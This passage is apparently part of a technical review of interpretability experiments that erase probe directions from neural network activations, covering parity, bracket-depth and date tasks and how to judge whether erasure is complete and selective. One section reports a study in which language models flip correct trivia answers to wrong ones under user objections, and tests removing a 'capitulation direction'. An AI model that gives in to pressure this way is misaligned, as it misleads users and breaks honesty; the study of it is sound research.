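A drop of 1 means that the network is reduced to guessing. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction caused drops of at most 0.05. Erasing the collected subspace caused drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while erasing random subspaces of the same size caused drops of at most 0.04. Jiang concludes that these networks do depend on the representations. The difference between deleting one direction and erasing the subspace may be smaller, because an appendix gives single-direction drops on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, which conflict with the main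 text.

The choice of layer also makes these large drops less surprising. In most of the parity and permutation networks, Jiang erased the label at the last layer, after which only a normalisation and the output layer remain. The network has to output this same label, so if the output layer is linear, as is usual, it is a linear readout of the label. Erasing everything a linear probe can read about the label will therefore ruin the answer almost automatically, whatever the earlier layers computed.

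The same reasoning casts doubt on the one exception. In one Mamba run on parity, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 0.514, close to chance, but the network still solved the task. Jiang treats this as the only complete erasure that did not harm performance. But if the output layer could still extract the parity, the new probe had probably missed a linear readout. Normalisation could in principle also explain the result, because it depends on the activation's length, which a linear probe cannot compute.

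The bracket results are more informative because Jiang erased directions earlier in the network, with at least one layer still to run. None of these erasures reached chance within 100 directions, and deleting 100 random directions out of 128 was also very damaging, so Jiang compared the networks after 32 deletions.

| Network | Layer | Relative drop, probe directions | Relative drop, random directions |
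|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Mamba | 2 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Mamba-2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| LSTM | 1 or 2 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| GRU | 1 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

Jiang then repeated the test on two pretrained models fine-tuned for the tasks, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, deleting up to 256 of their 768 directions.

| Task | Model | Layers | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Relative drop | Random directions |
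|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia | 9–11 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba | 22–23 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth | Pythia | 6–10 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 20–23 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The drops on parity are far larger than those from random subspaces, but they come from layers at or near the end of the models (the last layer is 11 in Pythia and 23 in Mamba). Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance, so the erasure was usually incomplete. Jiang regards the drops as lower bounds on the drops that complete erasure would cause. But they could overstate how much the models depend on the label, because 256 directions can carry a lot of other information. The random subspaces had the same number of directions as the erased ones, but not necessarily the same variance.

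### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

Jiang also deleted the probe's direction at each layer of the pretrained models in turn. For bracket depth, the deletion never did the most damage at the layer with the most accurate probe.

| Model | Best probe layer | Drop there | Most damaging layer | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21% |
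| Mamba-130M | 23 | 1% | 19 | 46% |

Probe accuracy was 99% at the best layer in all three, so high accuracy does not predict a large effect. The distance between the layers means less, because the probe in Pythia-160M was already near its maximum from layer 6, and tiny differences in accuracy determine which layer counts as best. Jiang suggests choosing the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. By that rule, the readable layer in Pythia-160M is between 6 and 10, depending on the training run, a range that includes layer 7. The damage also varied widely between runs. On parity, the two layers coincided in Pythia-160M, and no layer of Mamba-130M showed a clear effect.

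Jiang took pairs of strings with different labels and copied Mamba's whole activation at layer 22, one layer before the end, from one run into the other at the position of the answer. This recovered 97.5% of the original answer's score on parity and 98.4% on bracket depth. The activation therefore nearly determines the answer, although none of the single-direction deletions in that model had a clear effect on parity.

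The probe and the deletion must also act on the same vector. Mamba's code returns a layer's own output separately from the running sum of earlier outputs, and the activation is the total of the two. Using the running sum alone gives the activation from one layer earlier. Jiang says this mistake led to an earlier impression that pretrained Mamba had no fragile layer.

### Completeness and selectivity

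An erasure should remove the whole property and nothing else. Canby and colleagues call these two aims completeness and selectivity, and measure both with separate validation probes. For the removal of a yes-or-no property, the validation probe should end up giving each value a probability of 0.5. If it gives the values probabilities q and 1 − q,

completeness = 1 − 2|q − 0.5|.

Selectivity compares the probe's probabilities for another property before and after the intervention. It is 1 if they stay the same and 0 if they change as much as possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but may have completeness near 0.

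On these measures, Khorasani and colleagues' last-layer edits have a reliability of about 0.87, compared with about 0.77 for AlterRep. In the final version of their study, Canby and colleagues found that more complete and more reliable methods had larger effects on the model's behaviour. Nonlinear methods were almost always more reliable than linear ones.

Completeness is an easier standard to meet than Jiang's refit because Canby and colleagues do not retrain the validation probe after the intervention. In the example h = (y, y), if the validation probe reads only the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate would count as complete even though y remains in the second. A refit would detect the remaining copy but not damage to other properties.

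Such damage is likely when properties are correlated, a central objection in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Suppose a target and a nuisance have perpendicular directions u and v of equal length, and they agree in 90% of the training examples. As in Klein's artificial data, the difference of class means for the target is then u + 0.8v. Deleting it removes 61% of the squared length of u and 39% of the squared length of v. If the network's behaviour changes, the partial removal of the nuisance may be the cause. Further rounds of projection would remove more of the target, but could also remove more of the nuisance.

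Iterative projection also targets only what a linear probe can read. If one class of activations lies at 1 or −1 along some direction and the other at 2 or −2, both classes average zero and a linear readout cannot separate them. An activation's distance from zero still identifies its class, and a later layer could compute it. Jiang found that probes with a hidden layer were hardly more accurate than linear ones on the unaltered activations, but nonlinear information could still survive erasure.

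A deletion can also change the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed this problem for interchanges. In their example, only the second of two components can affect the output, and it is 0 for every real input. Removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 from the activation (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5). The second component is no longer 0, so the output may change even though the network never used the first component.

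Probe directions are less prone to this because a component that never varies cannot help a probe, so a penalised probe gives it no weight. The risk is greater for the optimised subspace in the date experiment, which was found by searching for directions whose deletion damages the answer.

### A direction for giving in to user pressure

The argument over small effects matters for attempts to remove unwanted behaviour. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Adil (November 2026) asked language models trivia questions and then objected to their answers. The objections included "Are you certain about that?", appeals to an expert, expressions of distress and reports of what other people think. Aamir and Adil counted a flip when a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

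Using questions that had produced both flips and correct answers that the model kept, they took the difference between the average activation before the flips and the average before the kept answers. They deleted this direction at every layer and tested the model on new questions. Before collecting any data, they decided to treat a direction as usable only if its AUROC was at least 0.70.

| Model | AUROC | Flip rate before deletion | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
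|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the strongest direction had a clear effect, reducing flips by about a quarter. Aamir and Adil infer that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters, even among probes that perform better than chance. Three models are weak evidence for this rule. The interval for the smallest model also includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction may have had the same effect. Llama's result is a clearer failure to replicate. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, passed the threshold with 0.720, but Aamir and Adil postponed its deletion test to save money.

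The direction may also partly encode the wording of the objection. Each question appeared once with each kind of objection, so a flipped answer and a kept answer to the same question always followed different kinds. Aamir and Adil checked this by computing a separate direction for each kind. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50, which suggests that they share something beyond the wording.

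They don't report refitting the probe after the deletion, or deleting random directions in Qwen2.5-7B for comparison. Random deletions would help show whether the 4.8 points depend on this particular direction. Refitting the probe would help explain the remaining flips. If a new probe could still predict them, the model might be relying on another encoding of the same tendency. Otherwise, the flips would be more likely to have other causes or to depend on something a linear probe cannot read.

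### What a refit would show about dates

The date experiment faces the same objection. Fadnavis and colleagues give no accuracy in their main results for a probe refitted after deleting the date directions, but such a probe would probably still succeed. At the same layer, a probe for four numbers (the sine and cosine of the date's angle and of twice that angle) had an R² of 0.98. The deletion targeted only the sine and cosine of the angle itself.

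Fadnavis and colleagues tried iterative nullspace projection but stopped at four directions. In Jiang's pretrained models, which were smaller, removing 256 directions was usually not enough to bring a parity or bracket probe down to chance. Fadnavis and colleagues also tried LEACE, which calculates the directions to remove in one step and needs no more directions than the target has numbers. Four would be enough for the sine and cosine, but the average activations for the twelve months can differ along eleven directions, so neither test fully erases the date.

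The refit and the effect on accuracy have to be read together.

| After the deletion | Accuracy on durations stays the same | Accuracy falls much more than after comparable random deletions |
|---|---|---|
| A new probe still reads the date | The model can do without these directions but may use the date in another form | The model depends on these directions, although the date survives |
| No linear probe reads the date | The model does not need a linearly readable date at the altered tokens | The model needs the date or something deleted with it |

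The published result probably belongs in the top left cell. It is good evidence that the probe's two directions are not the model's only source for the date, but weak evidence that the model ignores the date information a probe can read. To decide between these explanations, the experimenters would need to erase the date at the tokens where it appears as well as at the final token.
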